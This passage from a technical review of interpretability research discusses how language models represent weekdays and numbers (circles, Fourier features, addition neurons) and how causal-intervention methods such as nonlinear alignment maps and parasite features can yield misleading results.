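| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
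| All directions (the norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The seven minima in Llama's norm are clear on a map but shallow, since sensitivity rises by only 12% between days. The effect is large along the circle, but that direction hardly affects the norm because it is one among thousands. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern is weak along the circle and practically absent elsewhere.

The names of the days amplify the sevenfold pattern but don't create it. Steering around the circle strongly changes the scores of these names, which could have produced the seven minima. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed 14 day tokens, each name with and without a leading space, from the output distribution. The total change shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of 14 tokens. The score of each day's name changed fastest near its own day, while the tokens whose scores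 changed near all seven days were unrelated to days. Their output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors were.

### Why steering is smoother at layer 28

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes and Gupta and colleagues found steps, but their experiments differed in both the prompts and the place they edited. The seven day names together had 73.9% of the next-token probability in the calendar questions and 2.1% at the end of the ordinary sentences. Gupta and colleagues chose the sentences because a question whose answer must be a day might itself make the model's responses discrete.

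They also repeated their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and found that the prompts mattered little. Steering the day token at layer 2 still produced steps, and sensitivity along the circle was 3.56 times higher between days, close to the 3.71 for sentences. Steering the last token at layer 28 on the same questions gave a smooth response.

The two edits act on different information. At layer 2, the day token carries the day named in the question, while the last token carries no usable information about the answer. Steering the day token produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and stopped working by layer 22. Steering the last token didn't work before layer 18 and reached 83% success by layer 31. An edit at layer 28 therefore changes an answer the model has largely worked out, with only a few layers left to turn small differences into steps.

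The smooth response near the output is therefore compatible with seven states. The steps don't rule out a continuous variable either, since later layers could sort a continuous input into seven categories. A more direct test is to look for real inputs that put an activation between two days.

### Looking for inputs between the days

Clock time is the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between days on the circle. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that stated a time and a day, such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", and examined the activation at the day token. The main direction of variation followed the hour, and the days formed a circle in the next two directions. When activations were averaged by hour, 99.8% of the variation between those averages lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

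The small part of the shift inside the plane was in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle increased steadily through the week, the start and end of each day would be about 26 degrees from its middle. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those observed for times of day.

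A small shift could still affect the model's predictions, so Gupta and colleagues tested this. They used 12 unfinished sentences, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour the model predicted. If the circle is a continuous clock, moving the day token's activation halfway to a neighbouring day should change the predicted time by twelve hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

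For comparison, they took the difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part along the circle, and applied an edit of the same size along the remaining direction. This moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The day token therefore carries time-of-day information that the model uses, but not in its position along the circle.

A point between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured each day. Activations stayed close to the angle of one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain, whereas simply averaging the two days would have put them at an angle midway between. With even odds, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the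 centre than with full certainty.

The average of all these activations would have been between the two days and looked like an intermediate value, although few individual activations were there. This was clear for days two or three apart, but the groups for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. In a larger Llama model, Wurgaft and colleagues also found that as the questions added larger numbers of days, the activations formed a series of circles stacked roughly into a cylinder. The model's answers became less certain from one circle to the next, rather than around each circle.

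Gupta and colleagues finally looked at ordinary web text, without guessing what might lie between the days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day, and used about a third to find the weekday plane and the rest to test it. At first, the gaps between days looked full, because activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

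They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. This removes any shift that the context applies equally to all seven days, but not a rotation around the circle. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. Context mostly shifts the whole circle, and sometimes changes its size, without rotating it.

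Without this correction, natural activations occupy the gaps between days in the plane. A point between Monday and Tuesday on the average circle may represent an ordinary Monday in a context that has moved the circle. The model presumably uses information outside the plane to distinguish these cases, so the angle around a fixed centre isn't enough to identify the day in ordinary text.

The excerpts also end at the day's name, and the model processes text from left to right. A time of day that follows the name, as in "Monday night", therefore couldn't affect the activations Gupta and colleagues measured. An intermediate code might appear at a later token, although they found that the weekday circle shrinks sharply after the day's name.

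### Editing at points that no input produces

An edit at a point between two days shows how the later layers respond to that activation, but not whether the model ever produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often move activations outside their normal range. Keeping edits close to normal activations doesn't solve the problem, since Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built cases in which such edits gave the expected answer through a pathway that the model never used on their natural inputs.

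This weakens the inferences from both smooth and step-like responses. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of spline might cause the high sensitivity between days, and that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. Their spokes are consistent with seven states, but the tests with real inputs are stronger evidence.

Edits at invented points are more useful for testing whether the arcs between weekdays encode a specific quantity. If the circle encodes time of day, moving halfway to the next day should change the predicted hour. That edit didn't change it, although another edit of the same size at the same token did. This is evidence against the arcs encoding time of day, but they could still encode something else.

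Continuity is easier to test when intermediate inputs exist, because a researcher can compare an edited activation with one from a real intermediate input. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, which can be anywhere along the slope. Steering along a curve fitted to real positions made the car move smoothly in the predicted frames, while steering in a straight line blurred it and then made it jump. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) used images that changed gradually in colour, height or rotation, and found that vision-language models' representations of these images moved along a straight line between the two end concepts.

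Weekdays are less likely than colours to have a continuous representation because the concept has only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Their results don't undermine the edits that replaced one day with another, because those edits used only the positions of the seven days. For Llama's weekdays, the evidence favours seven states in a plane, which a linear classifier can tell apart once it accounts for the shifts that context causes.

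## Calendar arithmetic done with base-10 number codes

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by converting the day or month into a number, adding as it would in an ordinary sum, and converting the result back. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then maps 14 to February. It doesn't use the more obvious method for a circle of seven days, which would find "three days after Friday" by rotating three sevenths of a turn from Friday. The evidence depends on how language models represent numbers, which also involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 and 12.

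### Numbers on several circles at once

A Fourier feature is a pair of activation directions that hold the cosine and sine of a number n for a period T:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

It works like a clock hand that makes one full turn each time n increases by T. Language models use several periods together. The number 14 has these positions in periods 2, 5 and 10:

| Period | Remainder of 14 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
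|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |

These positions identify only the last digit, since 4, 14 and 24 share all of them. These numbers have different positions at longer periods. With a period of 100, 4 is at 14.4° and 14 is at 50.4°.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of Feucht and colleagues' work, says the shorter periods likely protect against noise, but treats the question as open. A circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbours are 36° apart on the period-10 circle and 180° apart on the period-2 circle.

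### Digits and whole values

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the total wrong, it was usually off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If it stored totals as points on a line, it would more often miss by one or two.

They then trained a circular probe for each digit of numbers up to 2,000. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. A single probe that placed all 2,000 values on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

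The comparison with the whole-value probe is uneven because that probe has to be far more precise. Ten positions on a circle are 36° apart, so a digit probe can be off by almost 18° and still be right, but with 2,000 positions the margin is only 0.09°. Other bases are a fairer control. In base 9, for example, the positions are slightly further apart than in base 10, and numbers up to 2,000 still have at most four digits. But accuracy in other bases was typically no higher than 20%. Base 5 was an exception, though its accuracy was still well below that of base 10.

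Digit circles are closely related to Fourier features. The circle for the last digit is exactly the period-10 feature. The angle for the tens digit is 36° times that digit, while the angle of the period-100 feature also increases with the last digit, by up to 32.4°. A probe for the tens-digit circle will therefore partly fit the period-100 feature, and vice versa, so high accuracy doesn't establish which one the model uses.

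To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the activation at the number to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This should change that digit by 5, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A comparable edit along a single linear direction produced the exact number less than 1% of the time.

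The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the edit usually missed its exact target even though the probes were over 90% accurate. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere before layer 3, where they made the edit.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that a better-suited probe can recover whole values. They studied models with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999 and trained probes on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Their best probe scores every number using a fixed table of sines and cosines. It identified numbers missing from its training data almost perfectly in nearly every model, and consistently outperformed a linear regression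 on the value.

Both of these probes are linear functions of the embedding. The regression's task is harder, because its output must be within half a unit of the right value on a scale of 1,000. As with the days of the week, the regression's failure is weak evidence that no linear probe can read the number.

### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation at the first number, a, as

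h(a) = C[a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C comes from a linear regression. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and they use that name for the whole structure.

To test the formula, they ran a model on one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the formula's value for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. They compared this with copying the whole activation from the other sum, copying only its top nine principal components, and two other fitted formulas. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer, including four other tasks:

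| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Top nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect of the whole activation. It also worked on numbers left out of the fit, but stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. On the last three tasks it did worse than the principal components, so GPT-J probably has other number information that the helix does not capture. For division, which depends mainly on a number's rough size, a smooth polynomial did just as well as the helix.

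Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined why a model would not simply add along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. On this range, even this close a fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6, enough to make most sums wrong. Adding along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time on sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

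On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. In period 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The total is 504°, or 144° after a full turn, which is the position of 4. Adding the two activations together would not do this, because the cosine of a sum of angles involves products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The addition step must therefore be nonlinear, even though a linear probe can read each cosine and sine along its own direction.

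Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier research on small networks. In GPT-J, they found that attention heads carry the helices for a and b to the final token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into the answer. They couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the angles. The helix for a + b fitted the final token less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspected that this model adds somewhat differently.

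### Locating the sum in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, along with plain sums. For offsets of up to one full cycle, such as twelve months, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

The model's errors are already evidence against rotation. With months numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, and offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the month and offset summed to 12 or less. Its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May, since both are four twelfths of a full turn. However, larger sums also tend to have larger offsets, which could be harder for some other reason.

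To find where the model combines the month and the offset, the researchers used DAS on the activation at the final token. Each layer of the model has an attention step followed by an MLP, which processes each token separately. The critical step was the MLP in layer 18. These are the interchange intervention accuracies on either side of it, in per cent:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
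|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Before this MLP, a researcher can swap the starting month without changing the offset. Immediately after it, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer works instead. In plain addition, the two inputs were harder to separate before the MLP, but the answer appeared at the same place.

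The answer's calendar circle appears late, in layers 22 to 25, but this is only weak evidence against rotation. Feucht and colleagues searched for the circle in the top five principal components, so they could have missed it in earlier layers. The answer circle that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral wasn't visible in the top components.

### Moving sums between tasks

Stronger evidence comes from copying the answer from one task into another. Feucht and colleagues took the layer 18 activation from "six months after August" and copied the part that lies in the answer subspaces for months and addition into an unrelated sum. If the model had already reached February, the output of the sum should become a month, or perhaps the number 2, whereas if it had computed 6 + 8, the output should be 14.

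The model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases and never answered with a month. This figure includes an "echo" in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the copied activation leaves it unspecified.

The copied activations also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. For example, 9 and 21 both correspond to September and would share a position on a twelve-month circle, but they produced different numbers after copying. When the model answered a calendar question wrongly, copying still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. One such question was "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to come from converting the sum back into a month.

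Copying also worked in the other direction. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Success rates reached at least 40% on all three calendar tasks, and for months they about matched the model's normal accuracy. The result for hours is less informative because the answers to those questions are numbers.

The weekday results are harder to interpret because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. Copying weekday answers into sums consistently gave totals four too high, as if Monday were 5. The results of a separate steering experiment best fit Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand the numbering. The case that the model uses base-10 number codes for weekdays depends more on which neurons it uses.

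### Steering with probes trained on addition

To test whether the sums are encoded as Fourier features, the researchers trained probes on the final token of plain sums such as "8 + 5 =". The probes reliably recovered the cosine and sine of the total for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers then applied the same probes to the calendar tasks, without training them on any calendar questions, and the activations formed circles with the same base-10 periods.

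The researchers then used these probes to change the model's answers. "Four months after March" gives a sum of 7, so the model should answer July. To steer it to June, they moved the activation to the position for 6 on each circle. For a target n′ and period T, the new position was

(αr cos(2πn′/T), αr sin(2πn′/T))

where r is the original distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor.

On average, the steering shifted probability to the intended answers on all four tasks, but it needed α = 10, which made every circle ten times its natural size. It was also unreliable on individual prompts, working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

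Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the Fourier features at layer 18 don't fully control the later computation, possibly because the edit leaves the rest of the activation in place, including any other traces of the old sum. An activation at ten times the normal radius is also far from what ordinary prompts produce, so the result is weaker evidence than the copying experiments, which used values from real prompts. Goodfire describes the account as "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

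### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that write the sum. They selected neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output lay largely within the answer subspace for addition, and found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. When they repeated the search for months, weekdays and hours, all but one of the neurons they found were among those 28.

They then measured accuracy with only these neurons active in the MLP, and again with only these neurons switched off. The calendar results are for offsets of up to one cycle:

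| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must contribute too. Switching off these neurons also reduced accuracy on reworded questions, for example from 95% to 50% on one alternative weekday prompt.

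As the sum increases, each neuron's activity rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the Fourier feature with the same period. Neurons that share a period each add a vector to that period's plane, and the total points towards the answer. No single neuron computes the remainder for its period. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if the short periods separate neighbouring numbers.

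These neurons also suggest how the model adds angles. In Llama's gated MLPs, each neuron takes two linear readings of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting value and the other mainly to the offset on calendar questions. Their product is the kind of term that the formula for cos(α + β) requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues don't reduce the neurons to that exact formula either, and they leave open how later layers convert 14 to February.

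### Number codes in other models

Fourier features are common, but the evidence that models depend on them varies. Štefánik and colleagues read numbers in ordinary sentences from six language models and found that probes based on sine waves were never systematically worse than the alternatives. However, Kadlčík and colleagues found one clear exception, OLMo 2 32B. Their sine-based probe did poorly on its number embeddings, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

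Probe accuracy also depends on the training task. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a circular probe identified the last digit from a small transformer's number embeddings 84% of the time when the transformer had learned nine-digit addition, but 11% of the time, close to chance, when it had been trained on three-digit addition.

For a direct comparison, *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the answers to sums in Gemma 4 12B, then edited only the 11 directions within it that best matched Fourier features. This recovered 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap may be partly because Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time.

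Juan and colleagues also isolated 13 directions that carry the number but hardly influence the digit the model is about to write. Swapping these directions between numbers with the same first digit left that digit alone and changed the following one as intended 77.6% of the time. A researcher who checked only the next token would have concluded that the model didn't use the directions.

### Using the day without using its circle

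When Engels and colleagues moved a day to a new position on the weekday circle, the model's answer changed to match. They described such circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. But Feucht and colleagues' account predicts the same result. If later layers convert the day's position on the circle to a number and use that number in the addition, moving Monday to Friday changes the number added, and the answer shifts by the right amount without any rotation around the circle.

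The main circle edits only swapped one real day for another, so the result would be the same whether the model rotates around the circle or looks up the answer. The edits show that the model uses the information in that plane, but not that it calculates with the angles between the days. A successful edit is evidence about geometry only if some other way of using the same information would have led to a different output. Copying calendar sums into plain addition meets this standard, because 9 and 21 land on the same point when rotating around a twelve-month circle.

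The same caution applies to the number helix, because replacing the helix for 5 with the helix for 8 would change the sum as expected even if later layers only identified the number and looked up the sum in a table. In Llama, the neurons that combine the inputs separately for each period are better evidence that the model calculates with the circles.

The two sets of calendar experiments also used different models, tokens and prompts. Engels and colleagues edited the day or month token in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with prompts that began "Let's do some day of the week math" or "Let's do some calendar math". Feucht and colleagues worked mainly on the final token of Llama 3.1 8B and used a question-and-answer format. Wording can matter a great deal, since two rephrasings of the months question reduced the model's accuracy from 81% to 51% and 19%. Feucht and colleagues don't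 assume that their mechanism extends to other models, and Mistral could still add by rotation.

The two findings are compatible for Llama 3.1 8B. The model can use the circle to identify the day named in the question, and the addition happens later, at another token and on other circles. A lookup only requires distinguishing the seven days, not representing positions between them, which is consistent with the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues found in the same model.

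## Interventions that succeed on untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that interventions can succeed even on a network with random weights if they use a flexible enough nonlinear map. The interventions in the earlier cases seemed to reveal something that trained networks had learned, but success with such a map may reflect the map more than how the network represents information.

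### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A researcher changes one of the algorithm's intermediate variables and makes the matching change inside the network. If the algorithm and the network give the same output after every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. DAS searches for such abstractions.

This test can distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input. Suppose the task is to decide whether b is true and at least one of a and c is true. One algorithm first computes "a and b" and "b and c", then checks whether either is true. Another first computes "a or c", then checks whether both the result and b are true. When b is false, setting "a and b" to true changes the first algorithm's output to "true", but setting "a or c" to true leaves the second algorithm's output at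 "false".

The matching change in the network is an interchange intervention. It uses an alignment map φ to turn an activation into coordinates, edits them, and uses the inverse φ⁻¹ to turn the edited coordinates back into an activation. Under the definition of causal abstraction, φ only has to be invertible.

### Any algorithm can match any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

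- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The second and third conditions are the least obvious. The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models whose final layer is too narrow for every word to be a possible top prediction, but this seems rare in practice.

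A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes the logical AND of two inputs, and at some layer it has these activations:

| Input | x₁, x₂ | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | (−1, 1) | False |
| 2 | 0, 1 | (−1, 2) | False |
| 3 | 1, 0 | (−1, 3) | False |
| 4 | 1, 1 | (1, 4) | True |

The later layers answer "true" if the first number is positive and ignore the second, so the network has finished the calculation by this layer. A researcher wrongly supposes that it still holds x₁ as a separate variable and will combine it with x₂ later.

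To make this hypothesis pass, let φ map the activation for input k to the coordinates (k, k), so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. Let the first coordinate represent x₁. Copying it from source s to base b gives (s, b). If s and b differ, no input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation.

With input 4 as the source and input 2 as the base, x₁ becomes 1 and x₂ stays 1, so the answer should be "true". The researcher can therefore set φ⁻¹(4, 2) = (1, 5), which has a positive first number. With input 1 as the base instead, the answer should be "false", so the researcher can set φ⁻¹(4, 1) = (−1, 5), which has a negative first number. Twelve pairs need a destination, and the plane has plenty of unused points whose first number is positive or negative. The remaining points can be paired one-to-one in any way. The IIA is then 100% over all 16 combinations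 of base and source.

The map contains a table of the right answers, so the map computes the AND after the edit. The general proof uses the same construction for a countable set of inputs. It assumes that different inputs have different activations, so that φ can distinguish them, and that every output has an activation that produces it, so that φ⁻¹ can map each pair to an activation. It also assumes that the network solves the task, because copying a value from an input to itself leaves the network's answer unchanged.

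No linear swap can achieve this. When input 3 is the source and inputs 1 and 2 are the bases, all three activations have the same first number, and input 1 is twice as far from input 3 as input 2 is. A linear swap shifts a base in proportion to its difference from the source, so it shifts input 1 twice as much as input 2. Input 2's answer should change to "true", so its first number must rise from −1 to above 0. Input 1's first number then rises even further, which changes its answer to "true" when it should stay "false".

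### Fitting the maps

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. To test this, the paper's experiments used reversible residual networks, or RevNets. Each RevNet layer splits the activation into two halves, u and v, and updates them in turn:

u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′)

F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(u′) and then F(v) recovers the original halves exactly, whatever F and G compute. Stacking more layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

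The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task from Geiger and colleagues, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The trained network, an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 units, solved the task over 99% of the time. The experiments tested the hypothesis that it computes the two equalities separately. With rotations, the IIA for this hypothesis fell substantially in the third layer. With RevNets, it was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible RevNet still reached over 80% on untrained networks, compared with about 50% for guessing.

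The maps failed when the algorithm's variable was the first object itself. IIA stayed around 50% for every kind of map, although the activations still distinguished the inputs. A RevNet trained on 1,280,000 swaps didn't get above 55% even on its training set, while one trained on 1,000 swaps reached over 99% on those 1,000. The RevNets could memorise a small set of swaps but couldn't fit the far more complicated function that the proof requires.

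Another experiment used the two algorithms from the a, b and c example, with each letter standing for whether a pair of objects matched. With rotations, the algorithm that computes "a or c" scored higher, and the other algorithm fell to around 50% in later layers. With RevNets, which are more flexible than rotations, both algorithms scored almost perfectly, so the scores no longer distinguished them.

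### Perfect scores on random language models

The 100% result comes from the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping its value between prompts should change which name the model outputs.

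Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this on four open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. They edited half the coordinates at a middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet RevNets reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized versions of all four. The two smaller models had a lower IIA when fully trained than when randomly initialized.

These random models don't meet the theorem's last condition, since they choose the right name only about half the time. They can still reach 100% IIA because IIA is measured only on edited runs. An edit mixes coordinates from two prompts into a combination that neither prompt produces, and training can change what φ⁻¹ maps that combination to. Without an edit, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the model's answers are as poor as before. Comparing IIA with the model's ordinary accuracy would therefore reveal the problem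 here, but it would not reveal a misleading map on a model that does solve the task.

The perfect scores also depended on the test set reusing names from the training set, though it reused no sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with different names, the RevNet failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still reached 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. The RevNet had probably learned something about particular names in the random model and something that applies to names in general in the trained one.

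More complex maps also succeeded earlier in training. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, even though the 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. A linear map came close only on the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the score of the most flexible one.

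### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Researchers could miss a nonlinear code if they allow only linear maps, but allowing any map could let them find almost any algorithm in almost any network. They have no principled rule for trading a map's complexity against its accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares this problem to the older debate about probes, which control tasks and various measures of probe complexity did not settle.

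The paper describes its theorem as relying on a form of extreme overfitting and suggests that generalisation to new inputs should be central to causal abstraction. It recommends choosing the map case by case. A linear map makes sense if there is reason to expect a linear code. Otherwise, the researcher has to study how the score changes with the map's complexity.

In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA closely followed the model's accuracy, which might suggest that the trained model has a linear code. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

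### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out arbitrary lookup tables, but a successful intervention can still be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) showed that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions so that they behave like a single variable.

Suppose part of a language model's activation is a pair of numbers, g and n. The number g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and it doesn't affect which verb the model writes. The number n is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. The false hypothesis is that gender determines the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

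Now use the linear alignment map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) and swap its first coordinate:

| Step | g, n | φ(g, n) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Source, "the woman" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| After the swap | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The edited activation has n = 1, so the model writes "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. The opposite swap gives n = −3, so the model writes "is", again as predicted. The map keeps n − g constant, so any change in g causes an equal change in n. The model never uses g to choose a verb, but the intervention makes it look as if it does.

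Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates two groups of inputs, with a steering direction, which changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. The map has to amplify the difference between the groups until it moves any activation across the threshold for the output. The same amplification applies to differences within a group, and these must stay too small to change the output. In symbols, the condition is

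S(M + t) / 2d < G

The two groups lie on opposite sides of zero along the discriminative direction, each more than d away from it, so they are at least 2d apart. S is the largest difference within a group. Along the steering direction, M is the farthest any activation lies from zero, t is the distance from zero at which the output is certain to have changed, and G is the smallest gap between an activation and that threshold.

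Rotations are harder to misuse because they can't stretch the activation. In the example, swapping one rotated coordinate can raise n by at most half the difference in g. That difference is 2, so n rises from −1 to 0 at best and doesn't become positive. If g were −2 and 2 instead, a 45-degree rotation would raise n to 1 and the swap would work. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

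### A parasite that looks like a carry

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. They applied a rotation, followed by an invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, then swapped one of those two coordinates. This method is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia 1B, it made the subject's gender strongly influence whether the verb was singular or plural on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

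Nobody would believe that hypothesis, so the mistake is harmless. Their second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might have a variable that tracks this carry. If so, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

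Earlier work using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, which could easily be mistaken for the discovery of such a variable. To check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed by 10 along the other diagonal. The sums' original positions were all in a region where the edit had no effect.

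They ran the same analysis on ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia 1B does compute. Singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and the same direction could both separate the prompts and steer the output. The perpendicular pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of how they drew the map.

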